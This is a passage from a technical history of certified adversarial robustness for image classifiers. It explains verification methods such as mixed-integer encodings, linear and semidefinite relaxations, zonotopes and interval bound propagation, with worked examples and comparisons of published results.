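The proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete also comes from Katz and colleagues. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, which places the problem in the class NP. To show that it is as hard as any problem in that class, they translated 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

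y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The value of y is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. A negation is 1 − q, which needs no ReLU. The clause outputs add up to the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied. A fast method for deciding whether the network can reach that total would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known algorithm does so in every case.

The network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so the translation also has to exclude intermediate values. (Katz and colleagues' formula for this step fails to do this, because every input from 0 to 1 meets their condition. Requiring q − max(0, 2q − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, repairs the proof.) The result concerns the hardest possible networks, and trained ones can be much easier to verify.

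### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handed the search to a general-purpose solver for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input x between ℓ and u and output y, they add a variable a that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. Four constraints then describe the unit exactly:

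- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ x − ℓ(1 − a)

For an input between −1 and 2, the last two constraints are y ≤ 2a and y ≤ x + 1 − a. Together, the constraints force the output to be 0 when a = 0 and x when a = 1.

Stable units need no binary variable, so tight bounds make the problem much smaller. Tjeng and colleagues first compute quick bounds by interval arithmetic, then solve linear programs for better bounds only on units that still appear unstable. They also discard any rival class whose logit provably stays below another class's. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units and ε = 0.1, the average time per image was 3.5 seconds. Replacing each pair of bounds with a symmetric pair, such as −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 2, raised the average to 4,598 seconds.

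That network had an average of 121 unstable units, which allows up to 2.7 × 10^36 combinations, yet the solver examined fewer than two subproblems per image. The network came from Wong and Kolter's (2017) *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, and they had designed and trained it to be easy to verify. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture had 546 unstable units and took 136 seconds per image. The solver left about 3% of the images undecided at its 20-minute limit. In a separate comparison on small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues' method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

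Even a few seconds per image is too slow for training, which processes every image many times. Certified training needed something cheaper.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the variable a can take any value between 0 and 1. For an input between −1 and 2, the constraint y ≤ 2a means that a is at least y/2. Putting that into y ≤ x + 1 − a gives y ≤ x + 1 − y/2, or

y ≤ (2/3)(x + 1)

For general bounds, the upper edge is y ≤ u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it encloses a triangle. With ℓ = −1 and u = 2, the corners are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The triangle always contains the true output, but it also contains many impossible ones. At x = 0 the unit outputs 0, while the triangle allows any value from 0 to 2/3. The triangle's area is half the product of u and the size of ℓ, so halving both bounds divides the area by four.

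Ehlers had used this triangle in 2017 as one step in an exact solver. Using the triangle alone replaces up to 2^k linear programs with one. In the toy network, the worst point in the relaxed problem is x = 1, where the first unit's triangle allows an output of 4/3 and the second unit can output 0. The margin there is 1.5 − 4/3, or about 0.17, which is less than the true margin of 0.5 but still positive, so the proof succeeds.

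### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

Solving even one linear program for each image and rival class would slow training too much. Wong and Kolter avoided this by using duality. Every linear minimisation has a dual problem, a maximisation in which any feasible point gives a lower bound on the original minimum, even if that point is not optimal.

In this problem, choosing a dual point amounts to choosing straight lines. Where a unit's output lowers the margin, the bound uses the upper edge of the triangle. Where the output raises the margin, it uses a line through the origin with any slope α from 0 to 1, since the ReLU never falls below such a line. The second unit of the toy network raises the margin, so

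g(x) ≥ 1.5 − (2/3)(x + 1) + 2α(x − 1)

With α = 0, the smallest value of the bound for x between −1 and 2 is −0.5, and with α = 1 it is −2.5. Both bounds are valid but useless. With α = 1/3, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.17 everywhere, the same as the exact solution of the relaxed problem. Wong and Kolter always set α to u/(u − ℓ), the slope of the upper edge, which is 1/3 for this unit. In larger networks, this choice may not be the best.

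The calculation resembles the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training. It starts from the margin's weights on the last hidden layer, −1 and 2 in the example, and multiplies them by the slopes 2/3 and 1/3. It then passes the results back through the earlier weights, where they add up to zero. An ordinary backward pass does the same with slopes of 0 or 1. For the original image x, the finished bound is

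J = w · x + b − ε‖w‖₁ − Σ over unstable units j of |ℓ_j| p_j

Here w and b are the pixel weights and the constant from the backward pass. The term ε‖w‖₁ is the most an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the output of a linear classifier with those weights. The last term is the amount the relaxation subtracts from the bound. If unit j's weight is negative, p_j is the absolute value of that weight times the unit's slope; otherwise, p_j is zero. In the toy network, w is 0, b is 5/6 and the last term is 2/3, so the bound is again about 0.17.

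The bounds ℓ and u come from applying the same procedure to each hidden layer in turn, as if it were the output. For the training loss, Wong and Kolter set the correct class's logit to 0 and each rival's logit to minus its margin bound. The cross-entropy of these logits is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss in the ball. For example, margin bounds of 1.2 and 0.3 give logits of 0, −1.2 and −0.3 and a loss of 0.71.

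Papers from this period usually report verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. Wong and Kolter's image networks had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, followed by a layer of 100 units.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Dual bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
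| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Dual bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | Dual bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

Robust training lowered standard accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST but more than doubled the standard error rate on Fashion-MNIST. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Computing the bounds requires one pass through the network for every pixel and another for every unstable unit, which Wong and Kolter considered completely infeasible for full-size photographs.

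### The semidefinite bound

At about the same time, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on a gradient bound like Hein and Andriushchenko's, but for ℓ∞ perturbations. It needs the largest ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient in the ball. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through the slopes of the hidden units, which lie between 0 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let each slope take any value in that range and looked for the largest possible norm:

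max over s, t of Σ over i, j of t_i · W_ji · v_j · s_j

W_ji is the weight from pixel i to hidden unit j, v_j is that unit's weight in the margin, s_j is the unit's slope, and t_i is a number between −1 and 1 that produces the absolute value. Maximising a sum of products like this is hard, and resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

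A semidefinite relaxation replaces each unknown number with a vector of length at most 1, and each product of two numbers with an inner product. For example, consider the maximum of −(ab + bc + ca) for three numbers between −1 and 1. The three products cannot all be negative, and the maximum is 1. Three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise inner products of −1/2, which gives 1.5. The relaxed maximum is higher than the true one, so it is a valid upper bound, and an algorithm can compute it efficiently.

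As with linear programs, any feasible dual point gives a valid bound. Raghunathan and colleagues trained the dual variables along with the weights. The slowest part of each training step was finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix for each pair of classes. The gradient bound depends only on the weights, so one calculation per pair covers every image. For a network trained another way, a standard solver took about 10 minutes per pair, or 8 hours for all 45 pairs of digits.

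Their MNIST network, which had 500 hidden units, reached a standard error of 4.2% and a verified error of 35% at ε = 0.1. Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same size on their own bound for comparison. The table gives each network's error under attack and under both bounds.

| Training | PGD error | Semidefinite bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear | 22% | 93% | 26% |

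Each bound was nearly useless on the network trained with the other, although both networks withstood most attacks. Training had evidently made each network more robust and also easier to analyse with its own bound. The linear bound gave the lower verified error for networks of this size, but Wong and Kolter note that their network had the higher standard error. Their method also applied to deeper networks, which explains most of the difference between 35% and their best result of 5.82%.

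*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later introduced another semidefinite relaxation, which applies to ReLU networks of any depth. The relaxation gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it.

### DiffAI: boxes and zonotopes

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, based their approach, DiffAI, on abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. Each network layer has a rule that takes a set containing every possible input and returns a set containing every possible output. If the rules are differentiable, a trainer can compute the worst logits in the final set and adjust the weights by gradient descent.

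The simplest sets are boxes, which store a lower and an upper bound for each unit. In the toy network, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1. The smallest margin within those ranges is 1.5 − 2 + 0 = −0.5, so the box cannot prove robustness. No input actually gives this margin, because an output of 2 from the first unit requires x = 2, while an output of 0 from the second requires x ≤ 1. Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues based their own training method on such intervals.

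A zonotope keeps track of this shared dependence. It expresses every value as a centre plus multiples of common noise terms, each between −1 and 1. The input of the toy network becomes 0.5 + 1.5e₁. A common way to handle an unstable ReLU is to enclose it between two parallel lines and add a new noise term for the distance between them:

- first unit: (2/3)x + 1/3 + (1/3)e₂
- second unit: (1/3)(x − 1) + 1/3 + (1/3)e₃

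The first unit contributes −(2/3)x to the margin and the second contributes +(2/3)x, so these terms cancel. The margin is then 7/6 − (1/3)e₂ + (2/3)e₃, which is at least 1/6. The zonotope therefore gives the same 0.17 as Wong and Kolter's bound. It takes more computation than a box because the number of noise terms grows with the number of unstable units. Mirman and colleagues offered several rules that trade precision against speed, and used them to train large networks that they could certify.

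### Scaling up in 2018

The slowest part of Wong and Kolter's method was computing sums of absolute values such as ‖w‖₁ for every hidden unit, because this requires each entry of w separately. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) estimated these sums by random sampling. They multiplied each entry by an independent random number from the standard Cauchy distribution and added the results, which gives a total whose absolute value has a median of exactly ‖w‖₁. For w = (3, −4), ‖w‖₁ is 7, so half of all such totals have an absolute value above 7. The median of 50 totals was accurate enough for training, and computation time grew in proportion to the number of hidden units instead of its square. They computed the exact bound at test time, so the sampling does not weaken the certificates.

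They also extended the method to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. The largest had 107,496 hidden units, more than ten times as many as any certified network before it. These are the results for single networks:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Hidden units | Time per epoch | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 28,064 | 667 s | 1.08% | 3.67% |
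| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 4,804 | 74 s | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 6,244 | 48 s | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 s | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 6,244 | 48 s | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 62,464 | 466 s | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 s | 71.33% | 78.22% |

The verified error of 46.11% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was a large improvement on the previous best of 80%. At 8/255, the residual network had 17 times as many units as the small one but gained only one point, and the large network did worse than the small one. Wong and colleagues explain that the robust loss strongly penalizes the weights and drives many to zero, leaving much of the network unused. The residual network's certified accuracy at 8/255 was 21.8%, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept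 45.8% accuracy under attack.

Wong and colleagues reduced the verified error further with cascades, in which each network handles only the images that earlier ones could not certify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a cascade lowered the reported verified error from 46.1% to 36.4% but raised the standard error from 31.7% to 35.9%. A later network's certificate shows that its own prediction is stable, but an earlier network might certify the perturbed image as a different class, which the cascade would then return. The separate networks' certificates do not rule this out, so the cascade figures are weaker evidence than those for single networks.

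### How loose the bounds were

Tjeng and colleagues used their exact solver to measure how much of the verified error was true error. The table gives a range for the true error where the solver reached its time limit on some images.

| Training, dataset and ε | PGD error | True error | Earlier verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual bound, MNIST, 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Dual bound, MNIST, 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 41.98% |
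| Semidefinite, MNIST, 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |
| Dual bound, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% |
| Dual bound, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% |

The first row was the first exact measurement of robustness over a full MNIST test set at ε = 0.1. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the dual bound overstated the error by almost 18 points, and PGD understated it by more than 4. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the network had over 100,000 units, the bound was at most 1.3 points too high, so better verification after training could have lowered it by no more than that. The network misclassified 73% of images even without perturbation. A tighter relaxation during training might have reduced its errors, because it would have penalised the network less for outputs that no real input could produce.

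The bounds were much looser on networks that were not trained for a particular relaxation. For small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked how much better such bounds could get. They showed that all the linear-relaxation verifiers they knew of fit within one framework. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation in that framework exactly, for ReLU networks trained normally or robustly on MNIST and CIFAR. The exact solutions only slightly narrowed the gap between the faster verifiers and PGD.

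This limit arises because the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a ReLU's possible input-output pairs, so a method that relaxes each unit separately cannot improve on it without better bounds on the unit's input. In the toy network, no such method can prove a margin above 0.17, although the true minimum is 0.5. At x = 1, the first unit's triangle allows an output of 4/3, while the real unit outputs 1. Ruling out the larger value requires considering both units together or splitting one into cases.

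The barrier applies to relaxations that treat a unit's input as a single number. That number is a weighted sum of earlier values, and Tjeng and colleagues had pointed out that bounds on those values can yield further constraints. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) reports a relaxation of single units that is stronger than the triangle relaxation and verifies substantially more in its experiments.

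### The outlook in mid-2018

By the middle of 2018, it seemed natural to conclude that better certified networks would need tighter relaxations. Wong and colleagues wrote that the strength of their bound depended entirely on how closely each layer's relaxation fitted that layer. Raghunathan and colleagues had proposed combining the semidefinite and linear bounds, as had Wong and Kolter. Bounds that took less computation seemed unpromising. Wong and Kolter had studied simple ones that track how much each layer can enlarge a perturbation, and found them typically many orders of magnitude worse than their own.

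## 2018: interval bound propagation

In October 2018, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind reported that one of the crudest relaxations available could train networks with better certified robustness than more elaborate relaxations could. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit and passes these intervals from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the final version of their paper gives a verified error of 67.96%, compared with 78.22% for Wong and colleagues' residual network.

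Interval arithmetic dates from the 1950s, and Tjeng and colleagues had already used it for quick first bounds in their exact solver. Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that IBP computes the same bounds as DiffAI's boxes and as the "constant verifier" in an earlier DeepMind paper by Dvijotham and colleagues. But they found that training with these bounds without further care gave unstable results. They worked mostly on a training procedure that made the bounds usable, and used the computation they saved to train larger networks for longer.

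### From pixel intervals to logit bounds

Each pixel value x starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε. Most layers of a network, including convolutional ones, multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights W and add constants b. For these layers, IBP describes each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, and computes

μ' = Wμ + b

r' = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The centres pass through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius is the furthest an output can move from its centre, which happens when every input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the output in the same direction. If a unit has weights 2 and −3 and both inputs have radius 0.1, its own radius is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

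IBP then applies the activation function to the two endpoints, μ' − r' and μ' + r'. For a ReLU, this gives the lowest and highest possible outputs, because a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises. For example, an interval from −0.2 to 0.5 becomes 0 to 0.5. The same rule works for any other increasing function, such as the sigmoid, and an unstable ReLU needs no special treatment.

The centre-and-radius form requires two matrix multiplications per layer. Working with the endpoints directly would require four, because positive and negative weights use opposite ends of the input intervals. Bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as running it on two images, whereas the computation needed for Wong and Kolter's exact bound grows with the numbers of pixels and unstable units.

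IBP outputs an interval for each logit. It then takes the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others, which Gowal and colleagues call the worst-case logits. If the correct class has the highest of these values, the prediction is certified. The certificate is sound because each interval contains every value its unit can take when the units before it stay within their own intervals.

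### A network worked by hand

Consider an image with only two pixel values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and let ε = 0.1. The network has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose that the logit of the correct class is h₁ + h₂ and the logit of its only rival is h₁ − h₂. IBP gives these intervals:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
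| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| h₂ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Correct logit, h₁ + h₂ | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Rival logit, h₁ − h₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 |

Both hidden units stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The correct logit is at least 0.8 and the rival logit is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0, which is not enough for a certificate.

The true margin is larger. Subtracting one logit from the other gives (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) = 2h₂, and h₂ is at least 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.4. An attacker can reach this value by setting x₁ to 0.5 and x₂ to 0.3, so the bound is exact. The separate intervals were too pessimistic because they allowed h₁ to be low in one logit and high in the other.

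Gowal and colleagues build this subtraction into the method and call it eliding the last layer. They subtract the rival's output weights from those of the correct class and apply the interval rule to the resulting margin, without computing intervals for the logits. Let w_c and w_j be the output weights of the correct class and the rival, and let r be the radii of the hidden units' intervals. Computing the two logits' intervals separately lowers the bound on the margin by (|w_c| + |w_j|) · r, while merging them lowers it by |w_c − w_j| · r, which is never more. The two amounts differ only for hidden units whose weights have the same sign in both classes. In the example, h₁ has a weight of 1 in both logits and a radius of 0.2, so merging raises the lower bound on the margin by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

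Merging does not remove looseness introduced in earlier layers. Suppose the hidden units are the same, but the correct logit is h₁ and the rival logit is h₂. The margin is now h₁ − h₂, and IBP's lower bound on it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. In terms of the pixels, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. IBP's bound is too low because h₁ equals 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.5, while h₂ equals 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.7. The box includes this impossible combination because it does not record that both units depend on x₁. Wong and Kolter's backward calculation would cancel x₁ before taking any worst case, and so would find the exact bound of 0.2.

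In this second network, the IBP bound is 0.4 − 4ε and the true minimum is 0.4 − 2ε. IBP can therefore certify only perturbations below 0.1, although the prediction is stable for any below 0.2. Depth makes this worse. Applying the same hidden layer twice turns the input into (2x₁, 2x₂), whose true radius is 2ε, but IBP gives 4ε. Ten such pairs of layers would make the intervals about a thousand times too wide, ignoring any narrowing by the ReLUs.

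### A loss with two parts

Training uses a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses:

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here z contains the logits of the unperturbed image, ẑ contains the worst-case logits, y is the correct class, and κ is between 0 and 1. The first loss measures the error on unperturbed images. The second is an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the ball, like the loss that Wong and Kolter computed from their dual bound.

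With two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). In the first example network, the margin on the original image is 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.37. The merged worst-case margin of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.51, so with κ = 1/2 the combined loss is 0.44. Without merging, the worst-case margin would be 0 and the worst-case loss would be 0.69, so training would penalise the network for an error that no input can produce.

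Earlier work by Mirman and colleagues and by Dvijotham and colleagues had used a softplus loss instead of cross-entropy. Softplus penalises the bound on each incorrect class's margin separately, while cross-entropy combines all the incorrect classes, so one that is already far behind adds little to the loss.

### Raising ε during training

A network with random initial weights has very wide intervals. If each unit has 500 inputs and weights of about 0.05 in absolute value, one layer multiplies the radius by about 25 and two layers multiply it by over 600. The worst-case logits then give almost no information about the network's actual behaviour, and lowering the loss computed from them does little to help the network learn about images.

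Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training. After a warm-up, they raise ε steadily to its final value while lowering κ. On MNIST, the warm-up lasts 2,000 steps and the change takes another 10,000. With a final ε of 0.4 and a final κ of 0.5, for example, the network trains at ε = 0.2 and κ = 0.75 at step 7,000. On CIFAR-10, the change takes 50,000 of the 100,000 training steps. The researchers recommend a final κ of 0.5, although they tried 0 as well and kept whichever gave the better result.

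The gradual increase in ε was essential. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network trained without it exceeded 11.35% accuracy. Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, 1,135 are 1s, so the best of these networks probably classified every image as a 1.

The final ε in training can also be larger than the one used for testing. On MNIST, the network trained at 0.2 had the lowest verified error at 0.1, and the network trained at 0.4 had the lowest at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the training value was 10% above the target, or 8.8/255 for a target of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues report that networks trained with larger values generalise better. A likely reason is that margins tend to be smaller on new images than on training images, so a network trained on a larger ball is more likely to remain verifiable on new images at the smaller test ε.

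### What the loss and the merged layer contributed

To separate the effects of the loss and the merged last layer, Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks of three sizes ten times in each configuration, always with the gradual increase in ε. These are the median verified errors at ε = 0.4, using IBP bounds alone:

| Training | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, separate logits | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
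| Softplus, merged last layer | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| Cross-entropy, separate logits | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| Cross-entropy, merged last layer | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

All four rows use the merged bound for testing, so the comparison isolates its effect on training. Switching to cross-entropy lowered the error at every network size. Merging the last layer helped the small network considerably with the softplus loss, but with cross-entropy it lowered the error by only 0.73 points on the small network and less than 0.1 on the others. Those gains are well within the variation between runs. In a footnote, Gowal and colleagues mention a more convincing improvement of 0.53 points in certified accuracy, from an earlier test with 32 runs of a small network at ε = 0.3.

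They also say that merging makes results more consistent from run to run. In the cross-entropy rows, the middle half of the runs covered a narrower range with merging for the medium and large networks, but a wider range for the small network.

Network size had a larger effect than merging did. In every row, the large network's verified error was more than 8 points lower than the small network's. The other changes helped less as the networks grew, which Gowal and colleagues interpret as a sign that networks with more capacity can adapt to whatever bound they are trained on.

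### Verified error on three datasets

Raghunathan and colleagues had found that a network trained with one bound can look almost worthless when evaluated with another. To compare training methods fairly, Gowal and colleagues verified the finished networks with Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer encoding, under the ten-minute limit per image described earlier. They used every test image, 10,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 26,000 for the house numbers. In the case they describe, a small MNIST network trained with Wong and colleagues' method, running out of time affected at most 58 of the 10,000 images.

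The table shows their best IBP networks. The PGD error comes from an attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. For the "Wong, retrained" column, they trained networks with Wong and colleagues' method and verified them in the same way. The last column gives the earlier published results they compared theirs with.

| Dataset and ε | Standard error | PGD error | Verified error | Wong, retrained | Earlier published |
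|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 3.01% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% | 7.27% | 10.21% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 26.92% | 19.32% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 49.96% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 79.21% | 78.22% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% | 37.96% | 37.56% |

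IBP's advantage was greatest at large ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it more than halved the previous verified error of 19.32%. Xiao and colleagues had reached that figure by training networks to have few unstable ReLUs, so that an exact solver could verify them. A peer-reviewed version of the IBP work, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), reports the same figures.

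Some of the comparisons make IBP look slightly better than it was. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the earlier result used for comparison was 78.22%, but Dvijotham and colleagues had already reported 73.33% at the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255. Against that result, the improvement was about 5 points instead of 10. On the house numbers, Dvijotham and colleagues' 37.56% was marginally better than IBP's 37.60%, although the abstract lists this dataset among those where IBP achieved the best results. DiffAI had also reached 18.0% on MNIST at 0.3, but on a sample of only 500 images.

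Gowal and colleagues also reported the best of several networks, choosing the network size and training ε by verified error on the test set. This tends to make results look slightly better than they would on fresh images. Their best MNIST network had a verified error of 15.01% at ε = 0.4 under IBP alone, lower than that of at least seven of the ten large networks in the comparison of losses. None of this could account for differences of 10 points or more.

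Network size does not explain all of IBP's advantage at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues could not run Wong and colleagues' method on their large network, which had about 230,000 hidden units, but results for both methods are available on two smaller architectures. On CIFAR-10, IBP's verified error was 72.93% on the small network and 72.33% on the medium one, compared with the 79.25% and 83.43% that Wong and colleagues had reported. Wong and colleagues calculated their figures with their own bound, which is looser than an exact solver, but Tjeng and colleagues had found that it overstated the error by at most 1.3 points on the residual network at this radius.

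The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 also improved between versions of the paper. In the first version, Gowal and colleagues reported a standard error of 47.91%, a PGD error of 64.53% and a verified error of 72.91%. A larger network and much longer training later lowered the verified error by 5 points, while the other two errors rose slightly. The gap between the PGD error and the verified error shrank from 8.4 to 2.7 points, so much of the gain may have come from making robustness easier to prove, with little change in robustness itself.

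### Images that the attack missed

Exact verification can also show whether the gap between PGD and verified error comes from missed attacks or missed proofs. In the example near the beginning, where the solver turned an "eight" into a "two" after PGD had failed, the network was medium-sized and trained with IBP. Gowal and colleagues examined the loss around this image and found two reasons for PGD's failure.

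The successful perturbation lay in a corner of the ball. PGD can bounce between the edges without reaching the corner unless its steps become small enough. Over much of the ball, the gradient also pointed towards a different side from the one where the adversarial example lay. More steps of the same size would not have solved either problem.

### The smaller radius on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 was the only setting where Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that IBP did worse than the method of Wong and colleagues. Wong and colleagues reported verified errors of 52.75% with the small architecture and 46.59% with the medium one, compared with 56.43% and 54.78% for IBP. IBP's large network came closest, at 49.98%, but this was still higher than the 46.11% of Wong and colleagues' residual network. The large IBP network did have a lower standard error than the residual network, 29.84% against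 31.72%.

Gowal and colleagues suggest that Wong and colleagues' bound gives better feedback during training when the radius is small. Their measurements fit this explanation. On the IBP network for a radius of 2/255, the IBP bound alone gave a verified error of 55.88%, almost 6 points above the exact solver's. Even after training, then, the bound failed to verify many images on which the network was robust.

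### Training time

On one graphics processor, with the small MNIST network, a pass through the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds because each step adds another forward and backward pass. Wong and colleagues' method took 2 minutes even with their random-sampling shortcut, about 34 times as long as IBP.

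Gowal and colleagues used much of that saving to train for longer. For CIFAR-10, they made 3,200 passes through the data in batches of 1,600 images, on 32 of Google's specialised processors. This gave a verified error of 67.96% at 8/255, compared with 71.70% for 350 passes and batches of 50. The shorter run would still have beaten every earlier result in their comparison, so only the last improvement of about 4 points depended on the extra computation.

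IBP's speed also let Gowal and colleagues try many more settings than a slower method would have. This may have contributed to their results, and the comparison of training methods cannot separate out its effect. Dvijotham and colleagues' method trained a second network to choose good dual variables for each image. Gowal and colleagues noted that this method includes IBP as a special case, so in principle it should do at least as well. They took IBP's equal or better performance as evidence of how hard the more complicated methods are to train.

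### How well the bound fits the trained network

The worked example showed IBP missing half of the true certified radius in a network with one hidden layer. On deep networks trained in the usual way, it certifies essentially nothing. The trained IBP networks are very different, as a comparison of two verified errors on the same networks shows:

| Dataset and ε | IBP bound alone | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
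| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| House numbers, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, exact solving for up to ten minutes per image proved robustness for only 48 more images out of 10,000 than IBP did with two passes through the network. Gowal and colleagues describe this closeness as surprising. The PGD error of 65.23% is a lower limit on the true error, so the IBP figure can be at most 3.2 points too high, and the solver's time limit can't be the only reason the two results are close. On MNIST at 0.3, the IBP figure can be at most 2.1 points too high. Wong and colleagues' dual bound had overstated the error of one of their own MNIST networks by almost 18 points at the same radius, although it is more precise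 than IBP on an arbitrary network.

Since the bound has a fixed formula, the difference must lie in the weights. Gradient descent on the worst-case loss favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, and it finds some that still classify many images correctly. Gowal and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that had two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units. They sampled many points in the ball around one training example and plotted the outputs together with the IBP box. Before training, the box was far larger than the set of real outputs. By step 800, it enclosed them much more closely.

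The table compares the share of images certified, so it shows that IBP was tight enough to settle nearly all the cases an exact solver could, but not that its margins were accurate. IBP could greatly underestimate a large margin and still prove it positive. It was still unexplained why training on such a loose bound produced more robust networks than training on a tighter one, and researchers worked on that question for years afterward.

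### The first certified network on downscaled ImageNet

Gowal and colleagues also trained what they believed was the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet. They reduced the photographs to 64×64 pixels, tested on the central 56×56 pixels, and kept all 1,000 classes. The residual network had 1.8 million hidden units, almost eight times as many as their large CIFAR-10 network and about 17 times as many as Wong and colleagues' largest.

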